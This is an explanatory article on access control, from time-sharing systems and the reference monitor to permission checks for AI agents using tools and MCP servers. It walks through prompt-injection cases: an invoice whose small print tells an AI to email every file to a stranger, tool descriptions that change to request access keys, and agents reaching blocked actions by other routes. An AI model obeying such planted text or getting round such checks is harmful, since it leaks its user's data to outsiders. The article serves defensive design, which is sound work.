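# Access control and permission boundaries, from early computer systems to AI agents

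## The basic terms, and what an AI agent changes

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource. A file server performs access control when it opens the payroll file for one employee but not another, as does a bank's website when it blocks a customer from viewing someone else's account. A permission boundary is the limit on what a person or program may do, together with the mechanism that enforces it.

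Most access control terms date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people first had to share computers with strangers. Engineers now apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action. A habit that worked well with ordinary software is no longer safe with these agents.

### Protection on shared computers

Researchers at MIT began work on the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) in 1961. A time-sharing computer switches among its users quickly enough for each to work as if alone. By 1965, according to the history site Multicians, CTSS had hundreds of registered users, served up to 30 of them at once on each of its IBM 7094 computers, and kept their files on disk. One person's program now ran alongside other people's programs and within reach of their files.

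Lampson (1971) remarked in *Protection* that a community of friendly and infallible users would need no protection. Real users destroy or alter each other's data, copy it without permission, or take more than their share of disk space and processor time. Lampson added that the same applies to programs. An error in one module can spread to another, and a customer may want to run a proprietary program when neither the customer nor the vendor trusts the other.

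Sharing also meant that people could need different permissions for the same data. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for her flights. The airline may want to keep the reservation agent from printing the list, so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management.

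A principal is a person, program or organization to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. In the example, each agent is a principal. A resource is anything to which the system controls access, such as the passenger list. A permission is one operation on one resource that the rules allow a principal to perform. The boarding agent has permission to print the passenger list, but the reservation agent does not. Saltzer and Schroeder also define a principal as the entity accountable for actions in the system, so when something goes wrong, people can use the records to trace the action to a principal.

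### The access matrix

Lampson arranged these terms in a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and in each cell the set of operations which that principal may perform on that resource. (Lampson wrote "domain" and "object". A domain is strictly the context in which a program runs, but for most purposes it can stand for a principal.)

Take Ana, who runs a small business. She keeps invoices in a folder that she shares with her colleagues, she has an AI assistant, and she employs an outside accountant. Part of the matrix might look like this:

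| | Invoice folder | Ana's mail account | Accountant's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | owner, read, write | owner, read, send | |
| Assistant | read | send | |
| Accountant | | | owner, read, write |

A[p, r] is the cell in the row of principal p and the column of resource r. The system allows p to perform operation o on r exactly when o is in A[p, r]. The assistant's cell for the folder contains "read" but not "write", so the assistant can read the folder but can't delete an invoice.

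Lampson also gave rules for changing the cells. The owner of a resource can add any entry to its column, which is how Ana gave her assistant "read" on the folder. Other principals can pass on their own entries only if those entries carry a copy flag. Lampson pointed out that without this restriction, nobody could prevent a half-debugged program from giving away access to whatever it could reach. Ana's assistant holds "read" without the flag, so it can open the invoices but cannot add an entry for the accountant to the folder's column.

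No real system stores the whole table, because nearly every cell would be empty. Designers can split it by column or by row. Splitting by column gives each resource an access control list, which shows the principals that may use it and how. The invoice folder's list is "Ana: owner, read, write; assistant: read". Splitting by row gives each principal a capability list, which shows the resources it may use and how. The assistant's list is "invoice folder: read; Ana's mail account: send". Each entry is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it.

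The two kinds of list hold the same information but make different questions easy to answer. With an access control list, Ana can see at once who can open her folder. With a capability list, she can see everything her assistant can reach, which she could otherwise learn only by searching every resource's access control list. Lampson noted that many systems combine the two. When a program opens a file, the system checks the access control list once and returns a capability for the reads and writes that follow.

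### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Before the system can use the matrix, it must know whose row to look in. Authentication is establishing which principal is making a request. Lampson illustrated it with an imaginary system in which processes (running programs) can interact only by sending each other messages. When process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the sender's number, and the sender cannot change it. The number does not need to be secret, because another process that learns it still cannot send a message that starts with it. People at terminals are harder to identify because the system controls neither the person nor the line, so it asks for something like a password.

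Authorization is deciding whether that principal may do what it requests. Saltzer and Schroeder used "authorize" to mean granting access in the first place, and the word still has both senses. In Lampson's system, the receiver looks at the number 6389 and decides whether to answer.

Delegation is giving another principal authority to act on one's behalf while that principal remains identifiable as itself. Ana delegates when she lets her assistant send mail from her account, provided the mail service can still tell the assistant's requests from her own. The outcome can still be wrong even if the service correctly identifies the assistant and confirms that Ana has let it send mail, because the service has no information about whether she wanted this particular message sent.

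### Permission and authority

The accountant's cell under "Invoice folder" is empty, but the accountant will still learn what the invoices add up to, because the assistant will read them and send a summary. The matrix records what each principal can do directly, but not what a principal can get others to do.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) bases its account of access control on the difference between permission and authority. It uses "permission" for the actions a program may perform on things it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects the program can cause, directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a Unix file that lists a machine's user accounts, but Bob does not. Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text. This breaks no rule, since Alice may read the file and may talk to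 Bob, but it gives Bob authority to read the file even though he has no permission to do so.

Programs do the same for each other all the time. A reporting program with no access to a set of salary figures can request their average from a database program that does have access, and the database program calculates and returns it. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of such cases but mostly discussed direct access, though they conceded that there seemed to be no conceptual reason to separate direct from indirect access.

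Authority without permission is often what people want. Ana, for example, would rather her accountant see a summary than have access to the whole folder. But authority is much harder to work out than permission. Bob's permission to read the file depends only on the current state of the matrix, while his authority to read it also depends on what Alice does. Permissions alone give a safe but crude answer. If no chain of permitted contacts leads from the file to Bob, he cannot get its contents. If there is such a chain, he might be able to, and Miller and Shapiro argued that ruling this out requires knowing how the programs along the chain behave. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both notions, including separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it might eventually do.

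### Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles

A matrix with the right entries still needs an implementation without holes. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this unusually hard, because the requirement is a negative one: the designer has to show that no unauthorized use is possible, which means anticipating every threat. Tests of many general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting at information they were not supposed to see. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

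- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it, so that a mistake tends to lock out someone who will complain.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on the secrecy of keys and passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
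- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys held by different parties, so that deceiving one of them is not enough.
- Least privilege: let every program and every user operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: have users share as little machinery as possible, because each shared part is a possible path for information between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

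Saltzer and Schroeder regarded these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one of them may have a problem, and someone should review it.

### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own produces text. If a user asks it to deal with some invoices, it can list the steps, but the user has to carry them out. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is the model's written request for the surrounding software to run a named operation with given arguments, such as "read file" with the name of an invoice. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines this software, called the harness, as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop.

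OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows how the parts work together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns an answer, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

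Two details of this loop matter for access control. First, the model never accesses a file or a mailbox directly. Ordinary software does that, and it can check a request before carrying it out. Second, whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text from which the model composes its next call. Codex labels the items in its initial prompt with roles such as "developer" and "user", which indicate how much weight the model should give them. These labels influence which call the model makes, but they do not prevent a call as an empty cell in the matrix does.

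Codex's prompt also describes its sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command may use. The description informs the model of these limits, but the sandbox is what enforces them. The sandbox covers only Codex's built-in command tool, so tools that a user adds have to enforce their own limits.

Many of those added tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A service that supports MCP runs a server, which supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives an example in which the application calls a tool named "get_weather" with the location "New York", and the server returns the temperature and conditions as text. Any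 application that supports MCP can use any such server, which helps explain the protocol's spread. The announcement of the July 2026 version put downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The specification describes the tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Many servers do not meet the access control requirement. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a 2026 measurement that found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, about 40 percent of which offered tools to callers without any authentication. A tool's presence on the list shows only that an agent can try to call it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes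 this from authorization, which governs whether the call may go ahead.

### Ana's invoices and the planted instruction

Ana asks her assistant to summarize the invoices in the shared folder and email the summary to her accountant. The folder holds twelve invoices that suppliers sent and Ana's colleagues filed. The model calls one tool to list the files, then another to read them one by one. The harness appends the text of each invoice to the prompt.

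The seventh invoice comes from a stranger posing as a supplier. Small print below the bank details instructs any AI system reading the invoice to email every file in the folder to a certain address before continuing. If the model follows this instruction as though Ana had written it, its next tool call is a request to send that address an email with twelve attachments. It may then finish the summary and email it to the accountant, so Ana gets what she asked for and notices nothing wrong.

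The stranger's sentence is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Wei and Xiong describe this as an attempt to use data as authority, and give the example of a document containing the words "also copy Bob".

The theft is hard to find in the matrix. The assistant had permission to read the folder and to send mail from Ana's account, and it did both. The stranger has no row in the matrix, and didn't guess a password or break into anything. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the stranger is Bob and the assistant is Alice, except that Alice knew she was passing the file on, while Ana knows nothing about it. Ana can't solve the problem by removing either permission, because the task she set needs both.

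### The assumption that no longer holds

Wei and Xiong argue that sixty years of access-control design relied on the assumption that trusted code fixes the set of requests a program can make, whereas an agent writes its own requests as it runs. Zhou and Zhang draw a similar contrast. In a conventional system, programmers specify in code which component calls which, and they keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent assembles its sequence of actions at run time, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

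This is too strong as a claim about the theory. Lampson's scheme was meant to work between programs that distrust each other, and Miller and Shapiro complained that the formal literature implicitly treated every program as hostile. An access matrix limits what any program, including an agent, can do directly, regardless of what led it to make its requests.

Everyday computing relied on this assumption, because programs have long had far wider permissions than they need. Miller and Shapiro gave the example of the card game Solitaire, which on the common operating systems ran with all of its user's permissions and could have gone through the user's email. They thought this indefensible. Most people tolerated it because they relied on a program's code to limit what it did, and Solitaire's code plays cards. Likewise, a mail program may be able to read every file its owner has and write to any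 address in the world, but its code sends a message when someone presses "send".

Suppose an ordinary mail program receives the stranger's invoice as an attachment. The program will display whatever the invoice says. Data can affect what the program does next, but only by selecting among actions that a programmer wrote into it, so the stranger would have to find a bug to make it send the folder away. The stranger doesn't need a bug to attack an agent, because an agent normally composes its actions from the text it has read. It can make any call that its tools will accept, with any arguments, and an outsider who can get a sentence into the prompt has some influence over which calls it makes.

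This removes the easiest way to turn Miller and Shapiro's "maybe" into a "no". An engineer could read the mail program's code and conclude that it would never forward the folder unasked, but a language model has no comparable passage to read. Training can make a model less likely to obey a planted sentence, but it can't guarantee that the model won't, and Wei and Xiong point to recent work arguing that agents may always be open to such attacks. Ana can count only on the limits that the software around the model enforces.

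Some of the difficulty would remain even if every invoice were honest. Ana named a goal and left the steps to the assistant. It might add up the invoices itself or upload them to a hosted service that extracts figures from scanned pages. The accountant gets the same summary either way, but uploading the invoices discloses them to another company, which Ana never knowingly chose to do. As Zhou and Zhang describe, whoever sets the permissions has to do so before the plan exists, leaving the agent enough room to find out what the task requires while limiting what it can do with what it finds.

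## The reference monitor: where access is checked

An access matrix needs a component to enforce it. This component receives each request, looks up the relevant cell, and refuses the request if the operation is not listed there. It is a reference monitor if it checks every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

### Three requirements from the Air Force

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It usually cleared every user of a machine for the most secret data on it, and so treated them all as equally trustworthy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which summarized an expert panel's work, explained that this rule could not simply be relaxed, because someone who could write programs on a shared machine might be able to write one that took over the operating system.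 Every test team the panel knew of had broken in, as did those in the tests Saltzer and Schroeder later described. Anderson added that even a failed attempt would not have shown a machine to be secure.

The panel blamed the way operating systems were built. A typical one had more than 100,000 instructions. The hardware's memory protection confined users' programs but not the operating system, which could read and write anywhere, so an error in almost any part of it could give an attacker everything. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) proposed moving the checks into one mechanism. Whenever a running program referred to data, a device or another program, this mechanism would compare the reference with those its user was authorized to make, and it would distinguish reading from writing. Anderson set three requirements for it:

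- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own references.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test it until they are sure it is correct.

Anderson's appendix on real attacks describes an operating system with a function that copied small amounts of data between a user's memory and the system's memory. The function did not check the addresses properly, so a user could overwrite part of the system with new instructions and seize control of the machine. The attacker could also change any checks in the overwritten part.

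Another system did check the values that programs passed to it, but only if they came from the user's part of memory. An attacker made one call that caused the system to save an address of the attacker's choosing in its own memory, then a second call that pointed to the saved address. Because the address was now in the system's memory, the system didn't check it. It jumped there and ran the attacker's code with full privileges. A Honeywell system leaked passwords. To look up a user name, it read part of its password catalog into memory that the caller had supplied, and it didn't erase that memory afterwards. The attacker asked about names that did not exist, got an error message each time, and read the passwords left behind. The attacker had no permission to read the catalog, but the system didn't check this way of reaching it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation addresses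 this weakness.

The size limit makes it possible to establish the other two properties. Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate a system of 100,000 instructions, and he took "small enough" to mean capable of proof.

Even a perfect reference monitor doesn't stop one of the attacks Anderson lists, the Trojan horse. The attacker offers people a useful program, such as a text editor, that also copies their files to a place the attacker can read. The monitor allows this because it checks the editor's references against the user's permissions, and the user is allowed to read those files and copy them there. The stranger's invoice affects Ana's assistant in much the same way, except that Ana doesn't have to install anything.

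### Access control among the security services

Computers on a network need protection from more than each other's programs. CCITT (1991), the international telephone and telegraph standards committee, set out five security services in its Recommendation X.800, which is technically aligned with the international standard ISO 7498-2:

- Authentication confirms who is at the other end of a connection, or where data came from.
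- Access control prevents unauthorized use of a resource.
- Data confidentiality protects data from disclosure, for example by encryption.
- Data integrity detects changes to data, and may also detect missing or repeated pieces.
- Non-repudiation gives the sender proof of delivery, or the recipient proof of origin, so that the other party can't deny it later.

Four of these services could work correctly and the stranger would still receive Ana's invoices. The mail service could authenticate the assistant, encrypt the message, deliver it unaltered and keep proof that it arrived. Access control is the service meant to stop the message.

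CCITT allowed a network to check access at either end of a connection or at any point between. A check at the destination protects the resource there, while a check at the origin or along the way can determine whether the sender may communicate with the recipient at all. The check can use an access control list, a capability, a password or a label on the data, as well as the time, route or duration of the access.

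### Deciding and enforcing

Wherever the check happens, it involves two jobs. ISO/IEC's *Security frameworks for open systems* (1996), whose access control part is also Recommendation X.812, assigns them to separate functions. The decision function judges whether a request may go ahead. The enforcement function sits on the path to the resource and carries out the judgment. For the email that Ana wants, the sequence is as follows:

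1. The assistant submits a request to send a message from Ana's account, with the accountant's address and the summary.
2. The enforcement function holds the request and asks the decision function about it.
3. The decision function applies the policy rules and answers "allow" or "deny".
4. The enforcement function passes the request on to the mail account, or refuses it and takes any other action required, such as raising an alarm.

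The decision function can use information about the requester, the resource, the request and its context, such as the time or the requester's location. It can also retain information from earlier decisions. All of this information must be securely bound to what it describes. For example, if a rule allows mail to "the accountant", the system needs a record linking that word to an address, and a stranger must not be able to edit the record.

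Separating the decision function from the enforcement function lets an organization keep its rules in one place and apply them at many access points. It also gives an attacker more to attack, since a forged "allow" sent to the enforcement function grants access as effectively as changing a rule. Anderson's requirements therefore have to cover both functions and the connection between them.

The Open Group's *Authorization (AZN) API* (2000) turned this design into a programming interface. An enforcement function calls the interface, which selects the relevant information, converts it into a form the decision function can use and returns the decision. As an example of retained information, the specification describes a bank whose cash machines record how much each customer has withdrawn that day, so that several small withdrawals can't add up to more than the daily limit.

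The Open Group normally required only the requester's identity and the names of the resource and the operation. That is too little for Ana, because "Assistant, mail account, send" describes both the email to the accountant and the one to the stranger, so both get the same answer. A program could pass further details, such as the recipient, in a free-form field, but it would then work only with authorization services that understood the field's format.

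Later standards kept the two functions but changed their names. XACML is a language for writing access policies. The edition published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes access control as deciding on a request and enforcing the decision. Engineers now usually speak of a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. In 2001, a participant on a mailing list of OASIS, the consortium behind XACML, traced these terms to the ISO/IEC framework.

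The US National Institute of Standards and Technology built its 2020 guide to zero trust, Special Publication 800-207, around the same decision point and enforcement point. Under zero trust, a request is not granted permission just because it comes from inside the organization's network. In the guide, the decision point consists of an engine that decides and an administrator that signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection. AuthZEN, a more recent standard from the OpenID Foundation, specifies the messages between the two points. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and optional context, and the decision point returns true or false. The request can include the recipient's address if both sides have agreed where to put it and what it means.

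### One tool call, four places to check it

Suppose Ana's policy allows the assistant to send mail only to her accountant for this task. The model has read the seventh invoice and now requests to send the stranger an email with twelve attachments. Software could stop this request at up to four places.

The harness gets the request first. It has Ana's original instruction, the text of every invoice and the full tool call, so it can compare the recipient with the accountant's address and refuse the call if they differ. Progent, for example, checks each call and its arguments against rules of this kind. But the harness checks only the call, not what the tool does afterwards. If the assistant also has a tool for running commands, the model can write a short program that sends the files, then ask to run it. The harness may receive nothing more informative than the program's name. An agent that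 can edit the harness's settings could also remove the rule.

An organization may also route its agents' tool calls through a gateway, a separate server that checks them before passing them on. The gateway can apply one set of rules to every agent and is harder for them to alter. It typically receives the call without the conversation that led to it, so it can reject the stranger's address but can't check why the model chose it. An agent can bypass the gateway if it can connect to a tool directly. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a study of checks on MCP-style agents, found that permissions granted call by call cannot inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorized destination. For example, if the planted text told the model to paste every supplier's bank details into the summary for the accountant, a rule about recipients would let it through.

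An operating-system sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to a running process. It would stop the home-made mailing program from contacting an unapproved server, regardless of the program's name or how the model came to write it. It can't distinguish between Ana's two emails, because both use an encrypted connection to the same mail provider, and her task needs that connection as well as all twelve files. An attacker can therefore work through channels the sandbox permits, or look for a flaw in the operating system that enforces it. If the mail tool runs on someone else's server, most of the action takes place outside the sandbox.

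The mail service comes last, and every message from Ana's account has to pass through it. It has the recipient and the attachments, but not Ana's instruction. Zhou and Zhang describe how a correct policy can lose its restrictions before it reaches the service. The policy permits one summary to one recipient, but the system that issues the assistant's credential grants a general permission to send mail. The service then validates the credential correctly and delivers anything to anyone. Even if the service did enforce the restriction, it would control only its own mail, and the assistant could still upload the folder to a website.

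Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything those controls let happen. The function α translates these effects into the terms of the policy, so that a particular transmission becomes "summary sent to accountant". The controls preserve the policy if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Allowed(P).

Under the formula, the controls may let something happen only if the policy allows it. Ana's general mail credential violates this rule because E(M(P)) includes sending the folder to the stranger. A system that blocks some permitted emails still satisfies the formula, though it is less useful.

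The harness has the most information about what Ana wanted, but it is among the easiest of the four to bypass. The mail service and the sandbox are harder to bypass but have little information about her purpose. A sensible design works out the recipient restriction where the task is known, passes it to the mail service to enforce, and uses a sandbox to block the other ways out.

### Why a system prompt is not a reference monitor

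A developer could instead write "only send mail to the accountant" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's text. This may well make the theft less likely, but it meets none of Anderson's requirements.

The stranger cannot delete the sentence but can add others that change its effect. The sentence also does not intercept calls to the mailbox, so if the model requests the wrong email, the harness carries out the request unless some other check stops it. Verifying the rule would mean verifying how the whole model responds to every text it might read, which is far beyond the analysis and testing that Anderson's panel had in mind.

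Having a second model review each call fixes part of this. The harness can send each one to the reviewer and block whatever it rejects, so the reviewer's decisions are enforced. But the reviewer's judgment is no easier to verify than the first model's, and if it also reads the invoices, the stranger can address instructions to it too.

Language models can still help set up a check. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model chose the rules for a task before the agent read any web pages. The model received only the user's request and a list of ready-made policies, and the user confirmed its choice. Ordinary software then enforced the rules, which stayed fixed until the user changed them. An instruction planted on a web page could influence the agent but not the choice of rules.

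### Confining the tools: AgentBound

Coding agents depend heavily on sandboxes because their main tool runs commands, and a single command can start a program that does almost anything. Codex's sandbox does not cover the tools that users add. Many of these are MCP servers that run on the user's machine with all of the user's permissions.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each such server, unmodified, in its own container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. A manifest, modeled on the permission lists of Android apps, declares the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses, and the container blocks the rest.

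Bühler and colleagues had language models draft the manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. About 83 percent of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74 percent needed to read files, so many needed both, which together make a leak possible. The drafts looked good, though the evidence from developers is thin. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, but 74 percent of the developers never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9 percent is based on 17 manifests accepted and four rejected. Better evidence comes from 48 servers for which two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand. The drafts matched these on 787 of 816 entries, or about 96 percent. Most of the errors were omissions, which tend to break a server rather than expose its user when access is denied by default.

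The container itself added less than a millisecond to an average operation and roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

In one test, a malicious server tried to steal the private keys that give access to other computers. Without the container, it succeeded. When the container blocked network access, the server could read the keys but not send them, and when the container restricted file access, the server could not read them either. The container also stopped a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address. It did not stop a clock server whose description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through another tool that was allowed to make them. Ana's problem is like the clock server's, because a container around her mail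 tool would allow connections to her mail provider, and the tool needs nothing else to send the folder away.

AgentBound also relies on the container software and the Linux kernel, which together are much larger than the systems that Anderson's panel thought impossible to validate. Its sandbox is a useful barrier, but it doesn't meet the size requirement for a reference monitor.

### Restoring the meaning of an action: ceLLMate and AC4A

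Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. A rule about clicks is almost useless, since a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it. Rules about browser actions are also easy to evade. When Meng and colleagues forbade an agent to go directly to a certain website, it reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result.

Their system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites instead. Placing an order on Amazon sends a recognizable request to Amazon's server, however the agent reaches the button. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap" that maps these requests to actions such as "place order", and policies would refer to those actions. If Ana's assistant used her mail through a browser, the sitemap could identify "send message" and the recipient's address, and a policy could allow messages only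 to the accountant's address.

The policies can also use information retained from earlier requests, as The Open Group's cash machines did. A rule that allows purchases under $50 would permit two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can count orders and block any after the first.

With suitable policies, ceLLMate blocked the prompt injections in WASP, a set of test attacks on web agents, but made browsing 7.25 to 15 percent slower. The best models chose and filled in the right policies for more than 94 percent of tasks. Some tasks still got the wrong policies, which is one reason to ask the user to confirm them.

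ceLLMate's coverage depends on its sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 operations of GitLab, a site for developing software, but they rely on website owners to write other sitemaps and keep them up to date. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, ceLLMate falls back to the browser's existing behavior, so a forgotten operation may go unchecked, which falls short of complete mediation. Because the prototype is a browser extension, the researchers also had to assume that no other extension interfered with it.

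The same question arises in AC4A, where agents call applications through programming interfaces. According to Zhou and Zhang, AC4A uses functions supplied by each application to determine which permissions a call needs, based on its operation and arguments. Reading the seventh invoice, for instance, would require permission to read that file. If the application's function omits a resource, even a correct check of the rules will be based on an incomplete description of the call.

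### Between the check and the use

An access check can be correct when it is made but wrong by the time the action takes place, which engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Anderson described an early relative of this error that Major Roger Schell had identified. While handling a user's request, some systems saved the return address in memory that the user's program could also reach. An attacker could start a long transfer from a file into that memory and then call the system. With the right timing, the transfer replaced the address after the system had saved it but before the system used it, and the system then ran the attacker's code with full privileges.

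Suppose the harness confirms that "invoice 7" is in the shared folder and then opens it. Between those two steps, another program replaces the invoice with a link to the payroll file, so the harness passes the payroll data to the model. A safer harness opens the file first, checks the file it has opened, and reads from that same open file. ZTAC, a research system described by Zhou and Zhang, applies this idea to agents. It identifies the actual object before deciding on a request and checks again at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

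Tools can change in the same way. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that behaves normally until its third use, when its description changes to include an instruction to read a configuration file and retrieve the access keys inside. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires a tool's definition at every call to be identical to the one the user approved. Software can enforce this by comparing the two texts, but the comparison does not catch a remote server that changes what a tool does without changing its description. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool might start forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same.

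On a shopping site, a rule may depend on a value that is out of date. ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page, so if an agent adds an item and immediately places the order, ceLLMate could check the old total and allow an order that exceeds the $50 limit. Meng and colleagues slow the agent down so that each action takes full effect before the next one starts. A complete solution needs support from the website. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button until it has updated the total.

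Ana's assistant could run into this without any attacker. Suppose that on Wednesday it prepares the email for delivery on Friday, and the system checks that the recipient is "accountant". If someone changes that entry in the address book on Thursday, the approved message goes to an unchecked address. To prevent this, the mail service has to check the actual address against Ana's policy when it sends the message.

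## Policy: who sets the rules

A reference monitor can enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Even if the mail service checks every message against Ana's policy, which messages it allows still depends on who may write that policy and whose rule applies when two people disagree.

### Owners and institutions

Under discretionary access control, whoever controls a resource decides who else may use it. For example, Ana can add and remove readers of her shared folder as she likes. Under mandatory access control, an institution sets rules that individual owners cannot waive.

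The US Defense Department defined both terms in its 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, quote the definitions. Discretionary control depends on who is asking, and anyone who holds a permission can pass it on, perhaps indirectly, unless a mandatory rule prevents it. Mandatory control compares a label on the information, which records its sensitivity, with the clearance of the person asking. An officer who writes a secret report cannot open it to an uncleared friend, even though he wrote it. (The Bell-LaPadula model turned such labels into rules for reading and writing.)

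Discretionary control lets people share without waiting for an administrator, but it relies on the programs they run to carry out their wishes. Anderson's Trojan-horse text editor exploits that reliance. Mandatory control relies less on programs because the label check applies to all of them, but somebody has to label everything and clear everyone in advance.

### Roles and separation of duty

Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that discretionary control was a poor fit for most companies and civilian agencies. A nurse uses patient records but does not own them, so she should not be free to give others access to them. Similarly, a hospital wants doctors to be able to prescribe medicine but not to pass that permission to anyone else. Many of these organizations also worry more about improper changes to data than about improper reading.

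Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, which are job functions such as doctor or bank teller, and an administrator assigns people to these roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn defined three rules for RBAC. Let AR(s) be the role that user s is currently using, RA(s) the roles s may use, and TA(r) the transactions authorized for role r.

- A user with no active role can run no transactions.
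- AR(s) must belong to RA(s).
- s can run transaction t only if t is in TA(AR(s)).

A transaction here is a program together with the data it works on. A bank teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need the same read and write access to the same files, and differ only in the program they may run. An access matrix of files would therefore give them identical rows. Ferraiolo and Kuhn acknowledged that checking whether a program has changed data properly can be as complex as the program itself, so their practical solution was to certify the programs and trust them. An AI agent has no fixed program to certify, and Wei and Xiong conclude that an agent working under a role determines what the role means as it works.

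By the mid-1990s vendors and researchers were using "role" for many different things. Sandhu (1997), in *Role-Based Access Control*, set out a family of four models, RBAC96, to bring order to them. The base model, RBAC0, adds sessions. A user who belongs to several roles can activate only some of them, and the session then has the permissions of the active roles:

permissions(session) = the union, over each active role r, of the permissions assigned to r.

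RBAC1 adds inheritance, so a physician has every permission of a health-care provider. RBAC2 adds constraints on which roles a user may hold or activate, and RBAC3 combines the two.

The best-known constraint is separation of duty, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive job alone. The usual example is a payment that one employee initiates and another authorizes. Under a static rule, nobody may hold both roles, and an auditor can check this from the list of role assignments. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought a static rule could be too rigid for a business. A dynamic rule lets one person hold both roles but stops him from authorizing a payment he initiated, so the system has to check his identity as well as his role each time.

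Sandhu warned that separation of duties fails if one individual has two user identifiers. With agents, this can easily happen by accident. If one agent prepares a supplier's payment and another authorizes it, the system counts them as two principals. But if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, one sentence planted in that invoice may be enough to mislead both.

### Attributes, relationships and use

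Roles become awkward when access depends on more than a person's job. Suppose a hospital limits certain records to staff who have recently had privacy training and are on the premises. With roles alone, it would need a separate role for each combination of job, training and location. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses a rule instead. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC as checking attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. For example, one rule can let all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as someone records her job and department, without anyone editing the rule or the patient records.

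The decision is only as reliable as the attributes it uses. If Ana's rule lets the assistant read anything marked "invoice", anyone who can apply that mark can give the assistant text to read. The attributes describe the requester and the file, but not why an agent requested the file or what it will do next.

A newer attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, resources, attributes and classes of policy as one graph. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) call the standard suitable for agents because it supports delegation and can change a policy in response to an event. For instance, sending the summary could trigger a policy change that ends Ana's assistant's access to the invoice folder. They report no trial of the standard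 with agents, and they ask readers how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

Consumer services have a different difficulty. Billions of people share photos and documents with particular friends, and job titles are no help. Relationship-based access control works from links between people and things, such as "owner of this photo" or "member of this group". Google's version is Zanzibar, which serves Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe how it stores each link as a short record of the form object#relation@user. In simplified notation, Ana's folder might have these two:

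- folder:invoices#viewer@assistant
- file:invoice7#parent@folder:invoices
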